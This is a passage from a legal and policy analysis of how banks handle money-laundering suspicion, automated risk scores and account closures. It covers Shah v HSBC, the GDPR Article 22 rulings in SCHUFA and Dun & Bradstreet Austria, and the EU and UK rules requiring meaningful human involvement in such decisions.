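HSBC could not claim that making the payments would have been an offence, because both sides accepted that the money was not the proceeds of crime. Supperstone instead found an implied term in the contract that allowed the bank to hold back a payment it suspected until it had consent. Shah's lawyers objected that no customer would think it obvious that he had agreed to protect a careless bank. The judge answered that the balance Parliament had struck in the Act required such a term.

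Shah would have lost most or all of the money he claimed even if Wigley's evidence had failed. The judge found that Zimbabwe's central bank had been investigating him before September 2006 and that its own concerns were the main reason for the seizure. HSBC could not have foreseen the seizure, and Shah could probably have paid Kabra from other funds. But HSBC could not rely on clauses in its standard terms that limited its liability, because it had not shown that they were reasonable.

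Shah also claimed that HSBC should have told him which agency it had reported him to, the reference numbers and the facts behind the reports. The bank replied that this could be tipping off. The section then in force, since replaced, made it an offence for someone who knew or suspected that a SAR existed to disclose anything likely to prejudice an investigation. The judge held that HSBC had no duty to give Shah the information and was obliged to withhold it until July 2007.

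The first SAR had led to a secret investigation by the Metropolitan Police. They were interested in the source of the money and in other people as well as Shah, so his innocence did not remove the risk. In June 2007 SOCA told his lawyers that it was not investigating him and never had been. Supperstone called this misleading because the police had investigated him. The American agencies' statement of September 2026 lets banks discuss the payments behind a report, but under the English test banks may have to keep even those facts secret if revealing them would harm an investigation.

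### When an analyst adopts a score

No court in the case had to consider a risk score, but the reasoning suggests how one would be treated. If a nominated officer reads a high score and concludes that the customer may well be laundering money, he suspects it. It should not matter that the score was his only reason or that the model is poor, since he needs no reasonable grounds. Wigley let his colleagues' suspicions influence him, and a score could presumably influence an officer in the same way. But an officer who confirms a recommendation without forming any view suspects nothing, and a bank that relied on that confirmation might have no defence.

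If a bare possibility of laundering were enough for suspicion, a bank might have to report every alert. At the invented bank of the first section, about 7% of alerts concern launderers, so an analyst who knows this could say of any alert, before opening the file, that there is a more than fanciful possibility of laundering. The court in *Da Silva* offered a way to avoid this result when it accepted that a person might entertain a suspicion and then, on further thought, honestly dismiss it. On this view, the analyst has to think about an alert before dismissing it. An analyst who dismisses a high-scoring alert without reading the file takes a risk, because a prosecutor could argue that the score gave reasonable grounds for suspicion.

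The bank would also have to prove what the analyst thought. Wigley had reason to remember a $28 million payment, and he had spoken to the bank's solicitors about it in 2007. An analyst who confirms dozens of recommendations a day is unlikely to remember any one of them five years later. A fluent explanation by an AI agent would be poor evidence of the analyst's own view, just as the clerk's draft was poor evidence of Wigley's. A sentence the analyst wrote at the time, in their own words, would be better evidence.

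The courts' confidence about human input seems dated now that Starling uses the agent described earlier. The agent's reviews can end in a SAR, and the bank has not disclosed whether a person approves each one. A bank that let software file reports and hold up payments by itself would have to argue that a company can suspect something that none of its staff suspects. That would be difficult after Shah, where the judge decided whether the bank was suspicious by asking whether one employee was, but the courts left the question open.

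### What remains for a court to review

A court can still ask whether anyone suspected the customer, and whether the suspicion was honest. Poor reasons matter only if they suggest that it was not genuine. Proving that the bank's model was usually wrong would therefore probably not help a customer if an employee had sincerely believed it. Hamblen also accepted that a bank might be liable for unreasonable delay in sending its report, or in making the payment once it had consent.

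The argument for protecting banks this far is that they have little choice. A bank that suspects money is criminal and pays it out anyway risks prosecution, and it lacks the police's powers and expertise to investigate. If customers could sue because a suspicion had weak grounds, staff might hesitate to report. The deadlines for consent were also supposed to limit the harm to customers, and Shah's largest payment arrived 13 days after he asked for it.

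Several judges have nevertheless been uneasy about the result. Hamblen quoted Mr Justice Laddie, who had said in an earlier case that an innocent customer whose account was blocked without compensation could see this as "a grave injustice". Lord Justice Ward had thought there was force in the complaint that a mere suspicion, which need not be reasonable, could do incalculable harm. At the trial, Shah's lawyer asked who should bear the loss when the customer is innocent. He suggested that any rule protecting banks should take account of insurance and of how much banks could afford to spend on checking, and that a judge could not settle these policy questions with an implied term.

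The evidence supports a narrower criticism. Wigley accepted that if he had spoken to his colleague Kalpana Shah, he would have learned that the customer's explanation was true. Asking her would not have tipped anyone off. He might still have reported the payment, because he continued to find it odd that the customer had moved the money at all. But the law gave the bank no reason to make him ask. By the previous section's formula, a bank for which missing a launderer is 50 times as bad as wronging a customer should act against anyone with more than about a 2% chance of being a launderer. If legal protection makes wronging a customer only a tenth as bad for the bank, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

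### Closing an account

HSBC also closed Shah's account. On 4 November 2006 he emailed a complaint about Roger Johnson, the head of the bank's Africa department, and six days later Johnson gave him notice of the closure. Shah's lawyers suggested that the complaint had prompted it. The judge did not have to decide whether the closure was justified, because the claim concerned only the payments and the information.

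To delay a payment as HSBC did, a bank must have a suspicion and ask for consent, but it can generally close an account by following the contract and giving notice. When the government presented new rules on account closures to the House of Lords in June 2025, it described closures as generally commercial decisions, according to Westminster Brief's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025).

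The new rules raise the minimum notice from two months to 90 days and require the bank to give reasons detailed and specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) explains that the rules apply only to open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, which excludes older accounts. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) points out that they bind payment firms and e-money firms as well as banks. They protect businesses and charities as well as consumers. HSBC first gave Shah 46 days' notice, which would be too short under the new rules, and later extended it to 110.

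A stock phrase about the bank's strategy would hardly count as a specific reason. If a bank had to tell a customer like Andrade that it was closing his account because it thought he ran a currency exchange, he could point out the mistake at once. According to CMS's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025/688*, the notice must also mention any right to complain to the ombudsman, and the rules have exceptions. How much the rules help a customer suspected of money laundering depends on those exceptions and on the law against tipping off. A bank that has reported a customer cannot safely give a reason that would alert him to an investigation.

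Closing an account because of an automated flag raises a question that *Shah* did not address. Gherson's *AI and de-banking* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, warns that the decision to freeze or close an account could be automated, but cites no court ruling on such a case. UK data protection law has rules on automated decisions that do not depend on whether anyone at the bank suspected a crime.

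## The European judgments on when a score is already a decision

In *Shah*, the bank's defence depended on whether an employee had been suspicious. Under EU data protection law, it can matter whether a person decided anything. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German company involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to do so.

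Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's reliability, behaviour or economic situation. Giving a bank customer a risk score easily fits that definition.

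A company may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, and a law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same safeguards. Without one of these exceptions, the decision is unlawful even if the person never objects.

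For decisions based on sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European bank would probably have to meet this stricter test if its software automatically closed customers' accounts because they had donated to a mosque.

### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that assesses creditworthiness. SCHUFA's score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which facts it had used and how much each counted. It also said that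 it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court held that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and the calculation was plainly automated. As for the effect on the person, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role.

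Under this reasoning, the score is itself the decision, so a loan officer who handles the application afterwards does not make that decision any less automated. The officer's actions matter only as evidence of how much effect the score has.

The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could be left with no one both obliged and able to explain her score. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would have decided nothing. The lender might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

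The judgment allowed SCHUFA to keep producing credit scores, but only under one of the exceptions. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law provided one. They had serious doubts, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### A score made inside the bank

Some account closures would fall under Article 22 even without this judgment. Automatic closure after two suspicious activity reports (SARs), for example, ends a contract without anyone considering whether to end it. The closure is automated even if people filed both reports, just as a credit score is calculated automatically even if it depends on facts that people recorded, such as an unpaid bill.

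A semi-automated closure, which an analyst approves, is harder to classify. The customer would have to argue that the score was already the decision.

The bank has a good argument that SCHUFA does not extend this far. The Court was ruling on a credit agency that passes its score to another company, and it described the gap in protection as a risk where three parties are involved. A bank that scores its own customers can't send them elsewhere for an explanation, because it holds the data, runs the model and makes the decision. Article 22 is also limited to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If every influential internal score counted as a decision, it would hardly matter whether a person took part afterwards, and the word "solely" would lose much of its meaning.

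However, the Court of Justice first based its conclusion on the wording of Article 22, then used the three-party problem to support it. That wording does not require two companies. A gap in protection can also arise within one bank, because if an analyst's approval takes the closure outside Article 22, the bank does not have to explain how the score works, however heavily the analyst relied on it. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner compared AI systems with credit agencies on the day of the judgment because both often do preparatory work for decisions, though a regulator's opinion does not bind a court.

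The wording seems to favour the customer, but the facts of the case are better for the bank. If the analyst had merely confirmed the software's proposal, a court could avoid choosing between them by finding that nobody had really examined the customer's case and that the closure itself was therefore automated.

SCHUFA applies more directly to scores that banks buy. A company that sells a score for how likely someone is to be a money mule is in much the same position as SCHUFA if banks close nearly every account that scores above, say, 90. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. A customer could therefore demand an explanation from the company that produced the score, even without a contract with it. But if a vendor only runs software on the bank's instructions, the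 bank remains responsible for how the data is used.

### A reviewer who nearly always agrees

The Court did not define "draws strongly". It relied on how often a low score led to a refusal, and did not examine how the lender's staff reached their decisions.

Most alerts have nothing like that effect. In the first section's invented bank, reviewers upheld only about 11% of them. The process resembles SCHUFA more closely at its last stage, if an AI agent recommends closing accounts and analysts confirm nearly every recommendation.

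A court would need to know how often analysts uphold recommendations against customers, which the overall override rate can hide. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 recommendations, 9,800 to dismiss an alert and 200 to close an account. If analysts accept all the dismissals and reverse half the closures, they agree with the agent 99% of the time, but half the customers facing closure keep their accounts. If they reverse just two closures, agreement rises only to 99.98%, although the agent's recommendation now settles almost every closure.

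Even then, the analysts may have read every file and agreed because the agent was right. To find out, the bank could have other analysts decide the same cases without seeing the recommendations. If the first group closes 98 of 100 accounts and the second closes 95, the recommendations probably make little difference. If the second group closes only 60, about 38 of the first group's closures appear to result from the recommendations.

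It is uncertain whether such a comparison would help the bank in court. A careful loan officer might have refused many of SCHUFA's low scorers anyway, but the Court of Justice did not ask how many. The customer would also find it hard to prove reliance on the score, because the bank has all the figures. The experiments described earlier can't replace those figures, because how far people followed the software varied by task.

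The reasoning in SCHUFA could matter in a dispute like De Winter's with bunq. Even if an employee had decided to investigate a high-scoring customer, a court following that reasoning might also consider how often customers with such scores end up blocked.

### Scores that only order the queue

If analysts eventually read every alert, a score that only sets the order may move a customer's review from Thursday to Monday, which is hardly a significant effect. The score matters more if analysts can see it while they decide, as they could at the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied.

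The ranking also matters more if analysts never reach the end of the queue. OCBC's analysts can investigate only a tiny fraction of the cases scored each week, so the ranking determines which cases they investigate at all. They confirmed 89% of the resulting alerts. A customer of a European bank with a similar system could argue that the ranking had in effect decided the case. The bank could answer that its ranking was accurate and that its analysts had rejected one alert in nine. The second point is stronger, because the accuracy of SCHUFA's scores played no part in the Court's reasoning.

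Article 22 offers much less protection against the opposite mistake, dismissing an alert that was justified. When software dismisses an alert that no person has read, the decision is fully automated, but the customer has no reason to contest it. If the customer is a launderer, the bank may have breached its monitoring duties. The launderer's victims have no rights under Article 22, because the decision was not about them.

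### Would an exception cover the bank?

Even if a score counts as a decision, an exception may allow it. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions. Banks have a legal duty to monitor transactions, but that duty does not obviously permit them to let software drop customers. The Wiesbaden court similarly doubted that a law on *using* scores could justify producing them. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation deals with account decisions separately and requires a person to take part in them.

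The contract exception looks no easier to meet. A bank would have to show that entering into or performing its contract with the customer required a decision by software alone, which would be hard for a bank that already employs analysts to review closures.

### A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

When Article 22 applies, the person may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor credit risk.

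Dun & Bradstreet scored CK and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. The company provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive.

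The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose other scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice put more emphasis on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, because she could not contest the decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But a company can't refuse to explain merely because its system is complicated. If Article 22 covered the model that Gerlings and Constantiou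 described, the bank could not justify a refusal by saying that nobody can follow several hundred decision trees.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an applicant might learn that she would have qualified if she had lived at her address for two years instead of five months. She could then check whether the five months is right and have it corrected if not, which would be difficult with a page of equations. Such an explanation can still mislead, because several other changes might also have reversed the decision and the company chooses which to mention.

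The explanation also has to be true. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, the company had to explain how it had reached the real one. Banks should therefore be careful with explanations written by language models. Some in OCBC's tests exaggerated a fact's influence. Such an explanation might be concise and readable, but it would not describe how the software had reached the score.

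The ordinary right of access, which applies even outside Article 22, can also cover a profile that the company has generated.

### Trade secrets and monitoring rules

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy prevented it from telling CK more. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's personal data. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected this rule because the interests must be weighed in each case.

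A bank has a stronger reason for secrecy than a credit agency. A loan applicant who pays off a debt after learning that this would improve her score has probably become a better borrower, but a launderer who learns that deposits below €7,000 would not have triggered an alert can just make smaller deposits. The Court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result could therefore help launderers avoid detection.

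But customers often don't need to know the thresholds. The table shows explanations that three customers from earlier sections might have received if Article 22 had covered their cases and their banks had not reported them to the authorities. It is also based on the assumption that the wrong label caused the freezes on Andrade's accounts.

| Customer | An explanation they could use | What the bank might withhold |
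|---|---|---|
| Andrade | The bank recorded the business as currency exchange, which raised its risk rating | How much each type of business adds to the rating |
| Owner of the hair salon | Repeated small cash deposits raised the score | The amounts and frequency that trigger an alert |
| Tom | The software linked him to a relative in the news, and an old loan supported the link | How the software matches names, and further details about the relative |

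Each of these customers could respond to the explanation, and none of them would learn much about how to avoid detection.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not settle whether a bank may withhold everything in the last column, because it concerned trade secrets and other people's data. The GDPR separately allows legislation to restrict access in order to prevent and detect crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Thresholds seem a good candidate for such protection, but refusing any explanation at all would be harder to justify. A bank could also show its thresholds to the data protection authority in confidence, as companies must with trade secrets, so that the authority could check whether the bank's explanation was accurate.

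Mattei's objection to explaining closures also applies to explaining scores, because a bank that explained only some scores would reveal which customers it had reported. A bank could reduce this risk by giving all customers the same limited kind of explanation, based on their own data and never on thresholds or reports.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital rules. The amendment would change the test for when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects to this change in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*. She worries that necessity could come to depend on how a company has designed its service rather than on whether automation is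 indispensable.

If she is right, a bank could more easily use the contract exception. At present, a bank's claim that software has to decide alone is weaker because analysts could review closures. Under the test she fears, an online bank might argue that its cheap accounts depend on automation. The Commission denies that it wants to weaken protection, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position dated 22 June. The omnibus would not amend the anti-money-laundering regulation, which would still require a person to take part.

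The Council, which represents the member states, took almost a year to agree on its position. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported in May that a compromise text affirmed people's right not to be subject to automated processing, except under certain conditions. The statement was in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but is not one of its operative rules. The Council was due to agree in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. It agreed on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

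Part of the Council's position could affect customers who use data requests to find out why a bank closed their account. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a company could treat a request as excessive if it could prove abusive intent, for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This is unlikely to affect a customer who asks once to correct a mistake.

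Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. It must do so before it can negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. EU leaders had called for a deal by the end of 2026. Article 22 applies in its present form until a new law takes effect.

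## The EU rule that a person must take part in account decisions

From 10 July 2027, a bank in the EU that uses software to decide whom to accept or keep as a customer must involve a person in the decision. This requirement is in Article 76(5) of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the EU's new law against money laundering, which binds banks directly without national legislation. The article allows banks to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or processes involving AI, but it also limits the data the software may use and gives customers the right to have a decision explained and to challenge it.

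The rule goes further than GDPR Article 22, which covers only decisions that software makes alone. If an analyst closes an account on an AI agent's recommendation, the rule applies because the decision results from a process involving AI. The customer doesn't need the argument used in SCHUFA, that the score was already the decision. Article 76(5) also gives its rights to "the customer", which could include a company or an association such as Agodjro's mosque. A bank might reply that the article is about personal data and so protects only individuals.

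### The data the software may use

The software may process only data that the bank obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which covers the checks a bank makes on its customers, known as customer due diligence. These data include the customer's identity, the purpose of the account, the source of the money and the transactions the bank monitors. A bank could not simply add a shopping profile bought from an advertising company.

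Other kinds of data are harder to classify. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, objects to draft EU guidelines on monitoring under which a change in a customer's IP address or device location should prompt a review. It points out that people go online from cafés and workplaces, and that a cunning criminal might use a neighbour's connection. If the final guidelines keep this passage, banks will have a good argument that login data are part of due diligence and that their software may use them.

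Suspicious activity reports (SARs) raise a bigger problem, because the duty to file them comes from Article 69, which is outside Chapter III. Read literally, the limit would stop software from counting a customer's past reports, so a European bank could not automatically propose closing an account after two reports. It might also prevent banks from training models on past reports. The Dutch Banking Association's good-practice paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* lists reports and closed accounts among the labels banks use for training. Banks could argue that the transactions behind a report are due-diligence data, and that lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted them to ignore their own suspicions.

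Chapter VI of the regulation also lets banks in partnerships exchange information about higher-risk customers. Before a bank drops a customer because of information from another bank, it must assess that information itself. Banks may share information generated by software only if people adequately oversaw the process. These rules could help stop a mistake like Andrade's wrong label from spreading between banks.

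The limit on data applies only to the software. A reviewer may consider facts that the system may not process.

### The decisions that need a person

A person must take part when a bank decides whether to accept or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce its checks on them. This also applies to decisions about occasional transactions, which are one-off payments for people who have no continuing relationship with the bank. The regulation requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision".

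The rule also covers decisions in the customer's favour. Software alone may not accept an applicant or relax the checks on a customer, so the rule offers some protection against letting in launderers as well as against dropping innocent customers.

Changes in the level of checks could require the most work. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and each month its software proposes changing the level of checks for 2% of them. Staff would have to review 20,000 changes, which at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a month, or the work of about ten full-time employees. The bank would have a strong reason to shorten the reviews.

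It is less clear whether a bank that dismisses an alert has decided to "maintain" the relationship. If it has, a person would have to consider every alert that a model now dismisses without human review. The Dutch Banking Association does not appear to read the rule this way, since it describes models that dismiss obvious false positives while staff check a random sample. Its reading seems more natural, because a bank that dismisses a harmless alert has usually not considered ending the relationship. But Article 77 requires banks to keep a record of how they assessed possibly suspicious activity, including the information they considered, even if they did not report it, so recording only a model's score might not be enough.

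The rule does not clearly cover freezes like Andrade's, because a payment from an existing customer's account is not an occasional transaction. The Dutch Banking Association lists blocked transactions among the decisions a person must take part in, which is more cautious than the wording requires. GDPR Article 22 may still apply to a freeze imposed by software alone.

The rule also does not list the decision to file a SAR. Article 69 makes a bank's compliance officer responsible for sending reports to the authorities, but does not specify how closely the officer must examine each one. An EU bank with an agent like Starling's might therefore find it easier to let the agent prepare reports than to let it close accounts.

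### The explanation and its exception

The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report as referred to in Article 69". The explanation has to cover the decision but not necessarily the software. A bank might satisfy the rule by telling Andrade that it had recorded his business as currency exchange, without describing how its model works.

Article 76 gives customers a right to an explanation, except on matters relating to a report. The Dutch Banking Association's description of the article as limiting what banks must tell individuals is therefore incomplete. The association also cites a case in which bunq's duty to fight money laundering outweighed a customer's request for a detailed explanation of the bank's model.

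Courts will have to decide how far that exception extends. On a narrow reading, a customer may not ask about the report or challenge it, but may still challenge the closure of the account. On a broad reading, the customer may neither ask for an explanation of the closure nor challenge it whenever it is connected with a report. A bank could then avoid explaining a closure by reporting the customer first. It would risk little, because Article 72 protects banks from liability for reports they make in good faith. The narrow reading would remove this incentive, but a bank that has reported a customer would have to choose its explanation carefully.

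Article 73 makes that harder by forbidding a bank to reveal that it has assessed a customer's transactions for suspicion, even if it decided not to file a report. A European bank could perhaps tell the owner of the hair salon that her deposits did not match the business she had described, but not that it had investigated them as possible money laundering. American banks may be more open about their suspicions, as long as they do not reveal a report.

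Article 76(5) does not specify who hears the challenge, how long it may take or whether the account stays open in the meantime. A customer could therefore win after the bank has closed the account. The preamble to the regulation, which the Dutch Banking Association quotes, offers a partial solution where a report must stay secret. The data protection authority could check how the bank used the customer's data and tell the customer whether this was lawful, but that check would not establish whether the bank had good reason to close the account.

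### What the new authority has published

The regulation does not define "meaningful human intervention". It does not specify a minimum review time, qualifications for reviewers, or whether they must contact the customer.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) could fill some of these gaps, but its draft guidelines on monitoring interpret a different article. According to AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026), the draft covers keeping customer information up to date and monitoring transactions. A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026) reports that the draft calls for effective human oversight of advanced tools where appropriate. The consultation ran from 3 June to September, and AMLA planned to issue the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

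Privacy First complains that the draft guidelines never say that human intervention must be meaningful. The requirement would still apply because it is in the regulation itself, but banks could be left without an explanation of it. Privacy First suggests that when a bank restricts or closes an account, it should give the customer enough time to reply and telephone if the reply is unsatisfactory, and that the employee in charge should know the customer's line of business. These steps might have helped both Andrade and Tom. But Privacy First doubts that people can assess the output of automated crime-detection systems at all, and wants to ban banks from using them. A large bank could not monitor all its payments by hand, so a ban would let many more launderers go unnoticed.

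### What counts as meaningful in Britain

British law describes the reviewer's task in more detail than EU law does, but it also gives software more freedom to decide alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Software may generally make a significant decision alone if the customer receives information about it and can respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as religion. A British bank could therefore involve a person only after a customer complains, while an EU bank will have to involve one before it closes the account.

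Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains what this means in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says reviewers should consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the outcome, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. They should review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement. The organisation should also record how the person took part.

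The ICO gives a frozen bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. It is less clear how the draft would apply to an automatic closure after two SARs. The ICO does not count software as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a business accepts. Unlike that rule, which involves no judgment of the customer, a two-SAR rule relies on recorded suspicions about the customer's conduct, though a bank might claim that it is equally simple.

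The ICO published this draft on 31 March. The law firm Hogan Lovells reported that a final version was due in summer 2026, so the details may change.

### The AI Act and fraud detection

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay alert to automation bias and override the output.

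The Dutch Banking Association points out that systems for detecting money laundering are not on the high-risk list. These systems hardly need the exception for fraud, because they do not assess whether someone will repay a loan. But a bank that also used its money-laundering score to decide who could borrow would be assessing creditworthiness, and could not safely rely on the exception.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which have not yet begun. Those for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, almost five months after Article 76(5) starts to apply to banks.

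The Dutch Banking Association argues that leaving money-laundering systems off the list creates no gap in protection, because the GDPR and the new regulation already contain strong safeguards. It describes meaningful human intervention as stricter than general human oversight. The association may be right about account closures, but that depends on what courts and supervisors accept as meaningful intervention.

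### Four reviewers

The ICO's criteria do not bind EU courts, but together with the EU rule's stated purpose of ensuring accurate and appropriate decisions, they allow a reasonable guess about how the rule would apply to four hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Can they examine the case? | Can they change the outcome? | Would the review plausibly pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 200 closures a day | Hardly, with 2.4 minutes for each | Yes, formally | No, unless someone else examined the closure |
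| Sees only the score | No | Yes | No |
| Must write a justification only for keeping a customer | Yes | Yes, but it takes extra work | Doubtful |
| Gathers new evidence | Yes | Yes, if the bank lets them act on it | Yes |

The first reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each closure only if they work eight hours without a break. That may be enough for some cases, such as when a customer has ignored several requests for identity documents, but nobody can properly examine 200 suspicions of money laundering in a day. The bank's best defence would be that another analyst had already done so, since the regulation does not require the person who intervenes to be the last in the process. But that analyst must have considered whether to close the account, and the analysts who investigated the hair salon had considered only whether to report it.

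A reviewer who sees only the score may be completely free to reject it, but she cannot tell whether it is accurate. Even if she reversed half the closures, she would be guessing. English law requires less for a suspicion, which after *Shah* could probably rest on a score alone. An EU bank could perhaps report the customer on the score alone, but it should not close the account without someone looking at the evidence.

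The third reviewer can read the whole file and keep any customer, but he must write a justification for each one he keeps. If he has 30 cases a day and needs 15 minutes to examine each, he has half an hour left in an eight-hour day. If a justification takes 15 minutes, he has time to keep two customers. He can keep a third only by working late or reading another file less carefully. Banks have a reason for requiring these justifications, because a supervisor who later finds a money launderer among the customers will ask why the bank kept him. But a bank that records no reasons for closing accounts will struggle to give customers the explanation they can now demand. It could solve both problems by requiring a short written reason for either outcome and allowing time to write it.

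The fourth reviewer should pass easily. He can phone a customer like Tom, hear about the family loan, check that explanation against the repayment and keep the account open. He may also discover that a customer's invoices are forged and close an account that the software rated as harmless. He must not reveal that the bank is assessing a suspicion, but he can ask what a payment was for. The regulation does not always require this much. A reviewer who carefully reads a complete file and can reject the recommendation should also pass, even if he collects nothing new.

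A prejudiced reviewer could meet all the ICO's criteria. The Citibank employees who turned away applicants with Armenian surnames took an active part in their decisions. Levitina (2024) argues that the law should set standards for the competence, knowledge and moral character of the people who intervene. A bank can test competence and knowledge fairly easily but can hardly test character in advance. It can instead compare each reviewer's decisions across groups of customers, as it should compare the software's.

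### Green's objection to relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that rules for human oversight of algorithms require people to do something they cannot reliably do. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents, including the GDPR and rules for software that helps American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Most of his examples come from government, but he writes that much of the analysis also applies elsewhere.

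He reviews research on how people work with algorithms and concludes that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that the policies require. He then argues that requiring this oversight can do harm, because it makes faulty or controversial systems look safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility for mistakes onto junior employees.

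The experiments described earlier give his first step some support, but their results were too mixed to show that reviewers never help.

Like the policies that Green criticises, Article 76(5) permits automated decisions on condition that a person takes part. The Dutch Banking Association already cites the regulation as a ground for automated decision-making. However, there are safeguards besides human review. Even a bank with excellent reviewers would have to limit the data its software uses and explain its decisions.

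Green would let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but only if the institution first proves that the arrangement is suitable. The agency would first justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish the justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

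A bank could carry out the first stage by testing its reviewers on cases with known answers, as described earlier, before introducing the software. It would need to decide in advance what result was good enough, and compare the result with how well the reviewers decide without the software.

Public approval would be harder, because a bank that published its thresholds would help launderers avoid them. A supervisor could examine the evidence in confidence instead. The same EU regulation similarly requires supervisors to verify, before banks begin a partnership to share information, that it has the required safeguards, including a data protection impact assessment. Article 76(5) requires no such approval before a bank uses software to help decide whose account to close.

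### What a person can add

One reply to Green is that reviewers can learn facts that the system lacks, as well as look for errors in its predictions. Tom's bank already had a record of his loan, but only Tom could explain it. The analysts in the fraud experiments could not ask the cardholder anything, so the results do not show how much such a conversation helps. Green, citing Reuben Binns, accepts that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis.

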